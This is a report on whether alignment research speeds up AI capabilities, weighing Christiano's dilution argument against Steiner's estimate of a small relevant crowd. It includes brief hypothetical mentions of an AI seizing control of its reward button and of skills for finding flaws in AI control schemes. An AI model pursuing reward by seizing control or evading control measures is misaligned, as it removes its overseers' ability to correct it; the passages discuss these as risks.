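# Does Alignment Research Speed Up AI Capabilities? The Argument That Its Effect Is Lost in the Crowd

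## What the dilution argument says

Alignment research is work intended to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Anyone who does it faces the question of whether their work will help someone build dangerous AI sooner, and whether that matters when so many people are trying to build it anyway. Many alignment researchers think that an AI far more capable than people could do enormous harm if it pursued the wrong goals, and that nobody yet knows how to give such a system the right ones. They want to find out how before such systems are built, and anything that gets the systems built sooner leaves less time to do so.

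Capabilities research is work intended to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same more cheaply. Both definitions depend on the researcher's aim, and a single piece of work can serve both aims. Suppose a customer asks an automated travel agent for the cheapest flight to Rome, and it books a journey with two nights in airports because that was the lowest fare. A researcher who finds a way to train such systems to act on what customers mean has made progress on alignment. The travel company also has a better product to sell, and its AI suppliers have a reason to spend more on the next model. Spillover is the help that a piece of alignment research gives to capabilities research, whether or not its author intended it. Many writers call this a "capabilities externality".

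Two kinds of alignment research come up constantly in discussions of spillover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that those people, or a second model that has learned to predict their ratings, would rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano describes his work on RLHF at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, as groundwork for harder alignment problems. RLHF also makes a model more useful to paying customers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. An alignment researcher may hope to use it to catch a model that behaves well for bad reasons, while an engineer may hope to use the same tools to learn how to design a stronger model.

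### Three meanings of "dual use"

People often call such work "dual-use". In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner pointed out that the term covers three different ideas.

Outside the field of alignment, a technology is dual-use if it can do good or harm on its own. Some nuclear technology can be used in a power station or a bomb, and a model that searches for medicines may also be able to search for poisons. Whether a technology is dual-use in this sense does not depend on what anyone else plans to do.

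Alignment researchers often use the term differently, to mean work that advances both alignment and capabilities. They usually judge this locally, by asking whether a method makes current models both better behaved and better at their tasks. Steiner cautions that such local measurements have no fixed connection to the chance of aligning a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities.

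Steiner's preferred sense of "dual-use" comes from strategy games in which players unlock technologies along the branches of a tree. Each technology arrives faster the more firmly its prerequisites are in place. Some branches end in safe superintelligent AI and others in unsafe superintelligent AI, and the players include people driven by curiosity, profit, haste or concern for safety. Steiner defines a technology as good if being given it would improve the chance of reaching a safe ending first, given the state of the game and how the other players behave, and as bad if it would reduce that chance. Research is dual-use if it yields an important prerequisite of both good and bad later technologies. Whether a result is harmful can therefore change from one year to another as the players around it change.

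The dilution argument concerns work that advances both alignment and capabilities. Its defenders can accept that alignment work spills over into capabilities, but they deny that the spillover has consequences worth worrying about. The right test, based on the technology tree, is whether the work makes a dangerous later technology arrive appreciably sooner. A higher benchmark score is cause for alarm only if it leads to that.

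Steiner also distinguishes two kinds of spillover. Some is inherent, because alignment is itself a kind of capability. A brilliant AI is useless to its owner if it doesn't do what the owner wants, so companies will adopt any alignment method that works on present systems, as they did with RLHF. Other spillover is instrumental. A researcher might study robustness, which is reliability on unusual inputs, as part of a larger alignment plan, and other people might use the results while ignoring the rest of the plan. Steiner is somewhat reassured about the inherent kind, since a method clever enough to make a dangerous AI workable is presumably clever enough to help with a safe one. He is not fully reassured, because if alignment research raises the economic value of large models that make plans in the real world, companies may be able to build dangerous ones before anyone understands how to build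 safe ones.

### Christiano's statement of the argument

The strongest general version of the dilution argument is a single sentence in Christiano's January 2023 post. He was answering critics who held that RLHF had hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more useful and profitable. The steps below set out his reasoning, with a final step added to apply it to one person.

1. People who do alignment research are a small fraction of the people working on AI.
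2. They are not trying to speed AI up, so person for person their work adds less to capabilities than the work of people who are.
3. AI research has diminishing returns to simultaneous effort. When many people already work on something at once, a few more speed it up by less than their share of the headcount.
4. Therefore the spillover from all alignment research is a small part of total progress in capabilities.
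5. Therefore the spillover from any one alignment researcher is negligible.

Some invented numbers show why this argument is persuasive. Suppose that one in a hundred people working on AI does alignment research, that each of them adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, and that the field is crowded enough that a 1% cut in total effort slows progress by only 0.5%. Alignment research then supplies about 0.1% of the effort, and removing all of it would slow progress by about 0.05%. Over ten years, the delay would be roughly two days, or a few minutes per researcher if there are several hundred of them.

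Because the three discounts multiply, a moderate error in any of them barely changes the conclusion. For alignment research to have brought dangerous AI forward by six months, the calculation would have to be off by a factor of about a hundred. The most likely source of such an error is the assumption that spillover is spread evenly. All three premises describe averages, and an average can be tiny even when a few contributions matter a great deal. Inferring a single researcher's effect from the field's average is therefore safe for most researchers, but not for anyone whose work accounts for a large part of the total.

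Christiano presents the dilution argument as a general expectation that the details of a particular case can overturn. He thinks the people who worry about spillover mostly do not engage with those details realistically. On this reading, the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a given piece of alignment research had a large effect, but it does not settle any individual case.

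The same post contains other defences of RLHF that are easy to confuse with the dilution argument. Christiano thinks that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became commercially important. This claim is about replacement, and it could be true even in a tiny field, as long as one other person was about to have the same idea. He also thinks that slowing progress now would lead to a faster and more abrupt advance later, which is a reason to worry less about acceleration, whatever its size. Either claim could be true or false regardless of whether the dilution argument is right.

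The argument also assumes, though the numbered steps leave this out, that the crowd is working on the thing that the spillover advances. A more recent exchange on LessWrong makes this assumption explicit. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) criticises proposals to make AI systems better at skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. It notes that some supporters also think the proposals are unlikely to help AI companies make real progress. Its author finds it hard to reconcile the beliefs that the research is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that capabilities researchers have already found everything easy to find.

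One commenter replied that the combination is possible. For example, one of the few living speakers of Ainu could make language models far better at debating ethics in Ainu without being able to make them much better at debating ethics in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily, because so many people have already worked on English. On this view, companies train general skills so intensively that an outsider can add very little. The reply seems right about general skills, but the commenter concluded from the same reasoning that there is more cause for concern about skills that would help an AI seize power and that companies are not trying to train, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to keep an AI under control. Since nobody else is working to improve those skills, an alignment researcher could plausibly have a large effect on them.

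### Whether research divides into alignment and capabilities

The claim that one group is small and the other large assumes that we can tell them apart. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that the usual way of doing this works. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he argued that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that using them to classify research by its effects causes confusion. Effects are hard to foresee. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life, and a deep discovery about neural networks would probably have equally varied uses. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is very difficult will see much of what a more optimistic colleague values as useless or harmful.

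Ngo's remaining objection is about how many capabilities researchers there are. He argues that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far beyond it. He thinks comparisons that count everyone outside alignment as a capabilities researcher are very misleading.

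A review of Ngo's post on the Alignment Forum accepts that a lot of research is inevitably dual-use, but holds that some approaches are still clearly worse than others, because they are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* recommends finer categories. It separates improvements within the existing way of building AI from the discovery of a new one, and treats even interpretability as too broad a category, since interpretability techniques may differ greatly in how much they help capabilities research. It also proposes judging a technique by how much effort other people will put into exploiting it for capabilities, and by how the results would differ if its inventor had never published it, rather than by its label.

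Ngo has since taken a harsher position. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that the distinction has lost most of its meaning because alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models). One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet. He recalls John Schulman, who was working on it, arguing that it counted as alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined, and by Ngo's account the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

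This is a participant's recollection, and Ngo says he is not confident the acceleration was bad for the world. But if he is even partly right about the history, the premise that alignment researchers are not trying to speed AI up is false for some of the most productive people who were called alignment researchers. Christiano could reply that deliberately building a stronger model is capabilities work, whatever the builder hopes to learn from it, and that the dilution argument covers only incidental help. He came close to saying this in the discussion under his own post, where he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact comes from safety-motivated people helping to train language models, not from RLHF. This reply saves the argument but narrows it, because belonging to an alignment team is no longer enough for a researcher to rely on it.

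Ngo's history also creates a problem for the claim about replacement. He expects that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its staff reasoned that somebody else would do the same if they did not. But the main candidates for "somebody else" were researchers at other companies who also described their motive as alignment and justified their work the same way. Each of them could be right that holding back alone would make little difference, even though the group as a whole made a large one. Christiano's argument is less exposed to this objection because its fourth step is about the spillover from all alignment research together. It therefore depends on that total being small, however small any single share is.

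The argument doesn't need a clean division of research into two kinds, but it does depend on how many people are doing work that would bring about the same dangerous result sooner, and on how much a given piece of alignment research adds compared with what each of them adds. Job titles are a poor guide to either quantity. Counting applications researchers overstates the size of the crowd, and assuming that no alignment researcher is interested in speed understates the spillover. Steiner, who accepts that alignment researchers are vastly outnumbered, tried to adjust the headcount for relevance and guessed that this leaves a crowd of about ten.

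## How the estimate of about ten is reached

Steiner published his estimate on 18 May 2023, in a few paragraphs of *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*. The estimate relies on the game of unlocking technologies described at the start of the post.

### The game behind the estimate

The aim is for humanity to reach a safe superintelligent AI on the technology tree before an unsafe one. Steiner assumes that once anyone unlocks either kind, the hastiest researchers immediately start building it. Winning would be easy if all the players shared this aim, but some don't, and even those who do have trouble coordinating.

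Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest route to a safe ending that avoids the unsafe ones. A weak player cannot decide where the field goes, so Steiner's advice is to work out which approach to AI is likely to dominate and do research that would favour safe endings within it. A few hundred alignment researchers are presumably weak players. The drawback of following this advice is that everyone else using the dominant approach can use their research too.

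The real tree is harder to play on because nobody knows its exact shape, and players can also act through politics and public opinion. Publishing brings a researcher money and prestige but lets everyone else build on the result. Organisations also differ in what they are good at. Steiner remarks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, is not just a small OpenAI. A simple headcount ignores such differences, which is one reason he adjusts it.

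A simpler way to think about spillover is as a ratio. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, argues that most alignment techniques both shorten the time until advanced AI arrives and improve the chance that it goes well, so people should compare the sizes of the two effects instead of arguing over how to label each technique. In the comments on *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a reply that appears to be Steiner's says the tree was largely a reaction to pictures like this, which summarised his decisions about research but did not help him lay out the reasoning behind them.

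The tree is also better suited to testing the dilution argument, which requires knowing what a technique makes possible and who else is working on it. A technique can have a very high ratio of acceleration to alignment and still not speed up capabilities, if a dozen other groups were about to publish it.

### Which kind of spillover the estimate covers

Steiner's estimate is mainly about instrumental dual use, where other people take one component of an alignment plan and ignore the rest. He worries less about the inherent kind, but gives an example. Suppose developers train an AI to get a person to press a reward button. While the AI is weak, it can earn presses only by doing the tasks the person sets, so the button makes it a better product. A much more capable AI could make plans to take control of the button. The method would then have helped pay for a system that it could not keep safe.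 Steiner thinks other people have less use for abstract work on what it would mean for an AI to share human values, and he would like that work to progress ahead of its practical applications.

The two kinds can be hard to separate. AutoGPT, a program popular in 2023, had a language model split a goal into subtasks and carry them out. It worked only to the extent that the model did each subtask faithfully, so that faithfulness, a product of alignment research, had become part of a more capable system.

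Steiner thinks the most important question about instrumental research is what entirely new capabilities it makes possible. He is less concerned about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better. He suggests that researchers ask whether other people would like to use a result, and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment.

### From 300,000 workers to ten

Steiner's worked example is robustness, or reliability on unusual inputs. In an abstract from ICML's *DL: Robustness* session, Leo Schwinn and colleagues distinguish unusual inputs that arise in the ordinary world, such as corrupted or rotated images, from worst cases that an attacker has altered to make the system fail. Alignment researchers care about robustness because an AI that behaves well in training must also behave well in situations its developers never tried. Companies care because a robust product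 works in more places.

Before turning to robustness, Steiner offers RLHF as a case in which alignment research has had an effect despite the number of other researchers. He then asks whether someone working on robustness for the sake of alignment would make a difference when so many others work on it for other reasons. He grants that there are many such people, and tells anyone entering the field to read their papers.

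He starts with 300,000 people working in AI and 300 working on alignment, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He adds "or whatever" to both figures, so he clearly means them as orders of magnitude.

Steiner then narrows the comparison to one subfield. By his count, the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field, had about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). One good paper's worth of work is therefore about a fiftieth of the subfield's work. He calls an impact of that size small but not negligible.

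The last step is to adjust for relevance. Steiner thinks most of the ICML papers deal with present-day applications and were not meant to help design a generally intelligent AI. An alignment researcher who expects such an AI will want a different kind of robustness, one more directly relevant both to making a superintelligent AI safe and to building it. His "guesstimate" is that this reduces the effective size of the crowd to about ten.

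Steiner uses this number against the dilution argument. A researcher whose contribution is one of ten has no grounds for assuming that it will be lost in the crowd. He expects readers to be surprised that so few people work on something so important, and replies that one might as well ask why there are only 300 alignment researchers. He says that most AI research isn't that focused on the future.

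That reply is less convincing when applied to the companies that were already trying to build general AI. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview* lists DeepMind 133 times among authors' affiliations, about as often as Stanford or Berkeley. DeepMind's stated goal was to build general AI, so future-minded people outside alignment were not especially rare at the conference, whatever their share of the 300,000.

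### Where the reduction comes from

The estimate falls from 300,000 to ten, a factor of 30,000, and the largest reduction comes from switching from counting people to counting papers at one conference in one year. ICML 2022 accepted 1,233 papers, according to Paper Copilot, so this step reduces the number by a factor of about 240. Selecting the 50 papers on robustness reduces it by a further factor of about 25, and selecting the ones judged to matter for superintelligent AI reduces it by a factor of five.

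Some of that reduction is fair, because most people who work in AI build or maintain products and publish no research. If robustness took up the same share of the AI workforce as it did of ICML, about 4%, 12,000 people would be working on it. That is implausibly many people to be advancing the science of robustness. Steiner says that a few hundred AI workers sometimes work on it.

Steiner's figure of a few hundred people is consistent with his 50 papers. In another of ICML's *DL: Robustness* sessions, the 11 papers on robustness or closely related security problems have five listed authors on average, which would give about 250 people for 50 papers. At that rate, though, ten relevant papers represent about 50 people. Steiner's figure of ten applies to someone who does a whole paper's worth of work. The average author presumably does a fifth of that, and so contributes a fiftieth of the relevant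 research. Steiner moves from workers to papers and then to an "effective handful" of people without accounting for the number of authors per paper.

The count of 50 is reasonably accurate. In the ICML (2022) list of papers, 78 titles contain the word "robust" or a variant of it, and a little over half of those papers concern neural networks. The others cover subjects such as statistics, decision trees and mathematical optimisation. More than a dozen further papers deal with attacks on neural networks, or defences against such attacks, without using the word in their titles, which brings the total to somewhat over 50.

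Searching titles for "robust" can also miss the most relevant work. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on the same list, is about agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but use them to pursue the wrong goal. That is very close to what alignment researchers mean by a failure of robustness, but the word isn't in the title. Session labels are no better as a guide. Seven of the 15 papers in the session where Schwinn and colleagues presented have little to do with robustness, including one on a neural network that learns to modify itself.

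A greater weakness is that ICML is only one place to publish. NeurIPS and ICLR have similar standing, and many researchers post papers online without presenting them at any of the three conferences. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, the worst-case inputs that make a model fail. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. Research on adversarial examples in deep learning began growing quickly around 2013, so the list averages more than 1,000 papers a year on one branch of robustness. Many of these will be minor, but a paper's usefulness to someone building a powerful AI does not depend on where it appeared. Companies also do robustness work that they never publish.

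### How much depends on the judgement of relevance

Steiner has no data for the step from 50 to ten. He argues that the number should fall because alignment researchers choose directions with powerful AI in mind, but he doesn't show how far. The following table shows how the estimate changes if a different share of the papers is relevant. The last column assumes that NeurIPS and ICLR each had as many robustness papers as ICML.

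| Share of papers relevant to superintelligent AI | Relevant papers at ICML (of 50) | Relevant papers at three conferences (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 30 |
| 60% | 30 | 90 |

Steiner's ten corresponds to 20% of the ICML papers. Across the plausible values in the table, the crowd ranges from fewer than three papers to 90. One more paper would make up over a quarter of the relevant work at the low end and about 1% at the high end, which is still far more than one part in 300,000. Steiner's exact number therefore depends heavily on the values chosen, but his broader claim, that the relevant crowd is thousands of times smaller than the AI workforce, holds even with large errors in either step.

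The abstracts partly support the idea that most of this research has modest aims. Steiner's example of a typical paper is a simple trick for protecting language models from attack, but the ICML session with the 11 robustness papers was mostly about images. One paper introduces a set of photographs of familiar objects in odd places, such as a plane on water, and finds that image classifiers do worse on them. Another helps a system trained to reconstruct medical scans of knees work on scans of brains. Neither seems likely to bring superintelligence closer.

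Other papers are harder to place. Alex Fang and colleagues studied why CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, was unusually robust to changes in its inputs. They tested five possible explanations and found that the main cause was the diversity of its training data. Their abstract does not mention superintelligent AI, but the result would interest anyone deciding how to train a large general-purpose model. At ICML's *Deep Learning: Robustness* session, Florian Tramèr proved that a robust detector of altered inputs could be turned into a similarly robust, though inefficient, classifier of them. Detection is therefore harder than many researchers had hoped. A general result like this might matter as much for future systems as for present ones.

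Such cases make motive a weaker guide to relevance. Researchers with no interest in superintelligence can produce results that help to build it, and researchers who think about it constantly may pick directions that lead nowhere. Steiner needs only the claim that alignment researchers choose more relevant directions on average. That is plausible, but a fivefold difference is a strong version of the claim. The difference also has to hold for the person making the calculation. An alignment researcher who writes an ordinary paper about image classifiers should compare it with all 50, because it has no special relevance to powerful AI.

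An "effective" crowd of ten could also mean either that ten of the 50 papers are fully relevant and 40 are useless, or that all 50 are a fifth as relevant as the alignment researcher's own. In the first case there are a few close competitors who might well produce the same result soon, but in the second there may be none.

Robustness is only one topic, and others would give different numbers. If a fifth of the papers on every topic were relevant, a topic with 200 papers would have 40 relevant ones, and a topic with five would have one. These figures also don't measure how much sooner superintelligent AI would arrive. Adding a tenth to the relevant work on robustness brings superintelligent AI appreciably closer only if a lack of robustness is part of what is delaying it.

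### What Steiner concludes, and what his readers disputed

Steiner does not think a small crowd is a reason to give up alignment research. A small crowd also makes a researcher's contribution to safety larger. Refusing all dual-use work would make sense only if every route to safe AI unlocked unsafe AI much earlier, and even then it would gain humanity a few more months at best. Otherwise, he thinks researchers have to accept some spillover as a common side effect of useful work.

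He also rejects the policy of never holding back. For important decisions, he wants researchers to predict the consequences several steps along the tree, and sometimes to turn down a project that looks safe and profitable on its own. This applies particularly to instrumental research. He recommends sketching the part of the tree that a project would affect and writing short stories about how people might use or misuse the result.

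His advice varies with the audience. He expects machine learning researchers new to alignment to need more warnings, and regular LessWrong readers to need more encouragement to do research despite its dual use. He also points out that prestigious work can attract funding and bring in new people. Where alignment overlaps with mainstream research on privacy or ethics, he sees little danger in others finding the results useful.

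Most commenters on Steiner's post did not address the figure of ten. One questioned the figure of 300 alignment researchers, suggesting that many more people work on alignment in secret. When another asked whether there was any particular reason to believe this, no one offered evidence. That number is not used in the steps from 50 to ten anyway.

A more useful comment was about how hard it is to predict which ideas will drive progress. If researchers cannot tell what will matter, they cannot know which of the 50 papers belong in the crowd. The same commenter suggested that discussions of AI safety, especially about systems that improve themselves, may have inspired some people to pursue general AI who otherwise would not have. Counting papers could not detect this kind of spillover. The commenter was unsure whether the overall effect had been bad, and also worried that secrecy about risky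 ideas might leave safety researchers unprepared for advances that everyone else was openly discussing.

Someone else asked whether the game still works if players disagree about which endings are safe. The reply, again apparently from Steiner, was that there is no perfect solution, and that researchers should take disagreement seriously, both as evidence and to help them work together, but should sometimes go ahead anyway. Another commenter argued that nobody can control a self-sufficient superintelligent AI, whatever alignment method its developers use. If that is right, the tree has no safe endings, and Steiner agrees that doing nothing would then be best.

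One commenter objected that the computer hardware of 2023 might be unable to run a dangerous AI even with the best possible algorithms. Dangerous AI would then have to wait for new chip factories. Another reader disagreed strongly, arguing that the hardware was already sufficient and that only a good enough algorithm was missing. If the first commenter was right, the small size of the crowd would not matter, because an alignment researcher could have doubled the pace of relevant work on robustness in 2023 without making dangerous AI arrive any sooner.

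## When a crowd dilutes an effect and when it does not

How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of a piece of alignment research depends on the size of the crowd, but also on how much of the work is useful for capabilities, how much of it repeats what other people are doing, and how much the problem matters to overall progress. The formula below combines these quantities. It is this report's own illustration, not Steiner's or Christiano's, and its inputs are round guesses.

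Time saved = b × k × s × T / N

T is the time a researcher spends on a problem, and s is the share of that work that spills over into capabilities. N is the effective crowd size, the number of other people working on the problem, each weighted by relevance. If ten people are working on a problem and another joins them for a year at half strength, the group does a twentieth more work that year, equal to about 18 days of its usual work. The factor k, which is at most 1, allows for extra work that duplicates what the others are doing. The factor b is the problem's share of overall progress towards powerful AI, so it converts time saved on the problem into time saved overall.

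Suppose a researcher works for a year, half of the work spills over, and duplication halves its effect. Then T is 365 days, and s and k are both 0.5.

| Effective crowd size (N) | Problem's share of progress (b) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 26 seconds |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.2 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 9 days |

The 26-second figure comes from treating everyone in AI as working on one enormous problem. The nine-day figure comes from using Steiner's crowd of ten and assuming that their problem is the only thing delaying powerful AI. If the problem accounts for only a hundredth of progress, the figure for the same crowd falls to 2.2 hours, so a small crowd working on a minor problem still has little effect on overall progress.

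Steiner's figure of ten is a number of papers. An average author does about a fifth of the work on a paper, so that author's share of the nine days is less than two days.

Moving from the whole field to one subfield normally reduces b along with N. If AI research consisted of 30,000 equally important problems with ten people on each, N would be 10, b would be 1/30,000, and the time saved would again be 26 seconds. Counting only the people on one problem raises the estimate only when that problem's share of progress is larger than its share of the workforce. In the 2.2-hour case, the problem has 1/30,000 of the people but accounts for 1/100 of the progress, so each person on it contributes, on average, 300 times as much to progress as the average person in AI.

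Steiner's argument holds only if something like this is true of the robustness work he has in mind. It could be true if powerful AI depends on a kind of robustness that hardly anyone studies. But the fact that few people work on it isn't evidence that powerful AI depends on it, because people also neglect problems that don't matter.

A problem's share of progress can change as the field advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a model in which the efficiency of AI training depends on the total compute used by two algorithms. If each uses half the compute, a 1% improvement in either raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, so b is 0.5 for both. If one then becomes nine times as efficient while the other stays the same, it uses only a tenth of the compute. Its b falls to 0.1, and the other's rises to 0.9. A problem that looks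 minor when an alignment researcher starts work on it may therefore be the main limit on progress a few years later.

### Duplicated effort

Christiano's premise about diminishing returns is a claim about k, an exponent in an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Economists often use this equation to model a technology's growth rate as proportional to research effort raised to the power k. If k is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If k is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds progress up by 41%, and if k is 0.2, by only 15%.

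k is likely to be below 1 because ideas are reusable. A second car factory doubles output, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Economists call the loss from duplication "stepping on toes". Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

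Published values of k vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier estimates from across economics and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values when studies measured effort by labour. For AI research, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes values that imply a k for labour of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, partly because computing power also drives progress. Its author, Thomas Kwa, calls these inputs educated guesses. At the other extreme, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes an estimate for the whole economy that assumes no duplication, which means a k of 1.

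Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain why the figure is hard to estimate. Often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. It is also unclear how broadly to define a field, a problem Steiner had with robustness. Progress in chess programs might depend on the few people working on the best ones, or on everyone who studies game-playing programs. New recruits to a growing field may also be less able than those already there, in which case a low measured k partly reflects their lower ability and understates what a capable newcomer adds.

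The case for dilution does not depend much on k. Varying k from 0.1 to 1 changes the nine days in the table to anywhere from two to 18 days. That difference is large, but much smaller than the difference between a crowd of ten and a crowd of 300,000.

The value of k for one person can also differ from its value for the field. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with Einstein and Niels Bohr, because people who think alike repeat each other's work. Alignment researchers often approach a problem from an unusual direction, so they may duplicate less work than another capabilities researcher would. In some cases, an extra person may have nothing useful to do. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because they must find, install and test improvements one after another.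 Where a field has already reached that limit, k for an additional researcher is close to zero and the spillover adds almost nothing to progress.

AI systems now do part of the research, which adds to the crowd. In its model, METR assumes that AI could automate between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which would make researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. If alignment researchers use the same tools, their output rises by the same factor and their share of the total stays the same. That would change if a company ran large numbers of AI researchers that nobody outside the company could match.

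### Lead time

The formula treats progress as continuous, but much research aims at a particular result that somebody either finds or doesn't. For such results, the useful quantity is lead time, which is how much earlier a result appears than it would have if its author had not produced it.

Suppose that each of N other groups has a 10% chance per year of finding the result, spread evenly over the year. Without the author, the expected wait is 1/(0.1N) years, which is ten years with one other group, one year with ten, and about five weeks with 100. The same mathematics appears in *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which models discovery as a race in which each searcher has an independent chance of success every round. When those chances are small and similar, running K searches at once cuts the expected time to the first discovery by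 roughly a factor of K.

The year's lead time is much longer than the nine days in the table, though both involve a crowd of ten, because lead time applies only to a researcher who has already found the result. Before anyone has found it, a researcher who joins ten equally able groups has a one in eleven chance of finding it first. Joining therefore shortens the expected wait from 12 months to about 11, a saving of 33 days. The formula also gives 33 days if T is that 11-month wait and b, k and s are all 1.

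These calculations assume that the groups search independently. If all ten are pursuing the same mistaken approach, the wait without the author could be far longer than a year. The number of groups that could find a result may also be smaller than the effective crowd size if the crowd consists of many people whose work is only loosely related.

Discoveries vary in how long the world would have waited for someone else to make them. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a forum post, notes that Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery mattered enormously, but without Scheele the world would have waited about two years for it. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, another post, suggests that nobody else was close to Claude Shannon's theory of information. The nearest work its author knew of was 20 years older and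 contained none of the central ideas.

Near misses like Priestley's are not rare. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) found many among papers that won Nobel prizes. It also checked 80 papers by hand to test a method for finding simultaneous discoveries. It classed 64 as simultaneous, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, which doesn't show that anyone else would have made the discovery. The other 34 were independent. Because the check was a test of a method for finding such cases, the figures are weak evidence of how often someone else is close to making an ordinary discovery.

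The lead time on a result is also only an upper limit on how much sooner powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI needs ten results and one of the others will take five more years, getting this one a year early makes no difference. It saves the full year only if everything else is done by then.

### Heavy tails

In the race against ten groups, the newcomer saves 33 days on average because it wins one time in eleven and then saves about a year. The other ten times it saves nothing. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. If the contributions of research papers are heavy-tailed, the average share is still 1/N, but the typical paper contributes nothing to progress and a rare one contributes a great deal.

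Erdil and colleagues tracked the open-source chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, measuring how much less computing it needed to reach a given level of play. It mostly improved in small steps, but it made one large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Counting every update as an equal share of the progress would greatly understate the contribution of that one. Progress in AI as a whole also appears to be concentrated in relatively few advances.

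The same can be true of an average as small as 26 seconds. If one in 10,000 such years of work accounts for the entire effect, that year saves three days. If only one in a million does, that year saves ten months.

A researcher who is choosing a project and can't tell whether it will lead to a breakthrough can still use the average spillover as an estimate, because uneven spillover across projects doesn't by itself raise the expected amount. Once the researcher finds that a method works far better than expected, that estimate no longer applies, because the average includes all the projects that failed. Spillover is therefore often most worrying after researchers have results and before they publish them.

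A possible breakthrough also should not be ignored just because it is unlikely. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers engineers designing nuclear reactors in which each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. With many components in many reactors, ignoring chances that small would soon lead to a catastrophe. Parfit concludes that people should weigh a tiny chance at its actual probability when the stakes are very high or when they take the risk very often. Both conditions may apply to research that could bring dangerous AI closer.

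### Whether small shares add up to a small total

The dilution argument becomes weaker when people infer from their own small share that the group's effect must be small too. Parfit examined this reasoning in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert, all intensely thirsty, and a thousand other people who each have a pint of water. Those with water can pour their pints into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he will not notice. Anyone who ignores effects too small to notice would have to say that nobody has a reason to contribute, although together the thousand pints greatly relieve the men's thirst.

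Shrader-Frechette (1987), who discussed Parfit's view in connection with the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters, found his three main arguments highly questionable but agreed with his conclusion that people ought not to ignore tiny harms to large numbers of others. Time is in any case easier to add up than pain, because a second counts even if nobody notices it.

The formula shows how this might work for alignment research. Suppose that 300 alignment researchers work on 30 problems, with ten alignment researchers and ten capabilities researchers on each. The 30 problems together account for a third of progress towards powerful AI, and s and k are both 0.5 as before. Taken alone, each alignment researcher brings powerful AI forward by about two and a half hours per year of work. Together the 300 speed up work on their problems by 22% and bring powerful AI forward by 27 days per year, or about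 nine months over a decade.

With a crowd of 300,000 and no special relevance, the same 300 people would together save only about two hours per year. Each person's share can be small whether the total is large or small, so the only way to find out is to add up the shares. Christiano starts with the total, but someone who argues that "my own contribution is a drop in the ocean" has not shown that the total is small.

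Parfit also argues that it is a mistake to judge an act by its share of the result instead of the difference it makes. Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth person joins them, each can claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives. But the four would have managed without the fifth, who could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Now suppose that only four rescuers are available and all are needed. Each one's share is 25 lives, but if any of them leaves, all hundred miners die.

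This is a reason not to read too much into Steiner's one-fiftieth of a subfield. The paper made less difference than its share if someone else was about to publish the same result, and more if the result was the one thing several other groups still needed. The fraction 1/N is a reasonable estimate of the difference only when contributions simply add up.

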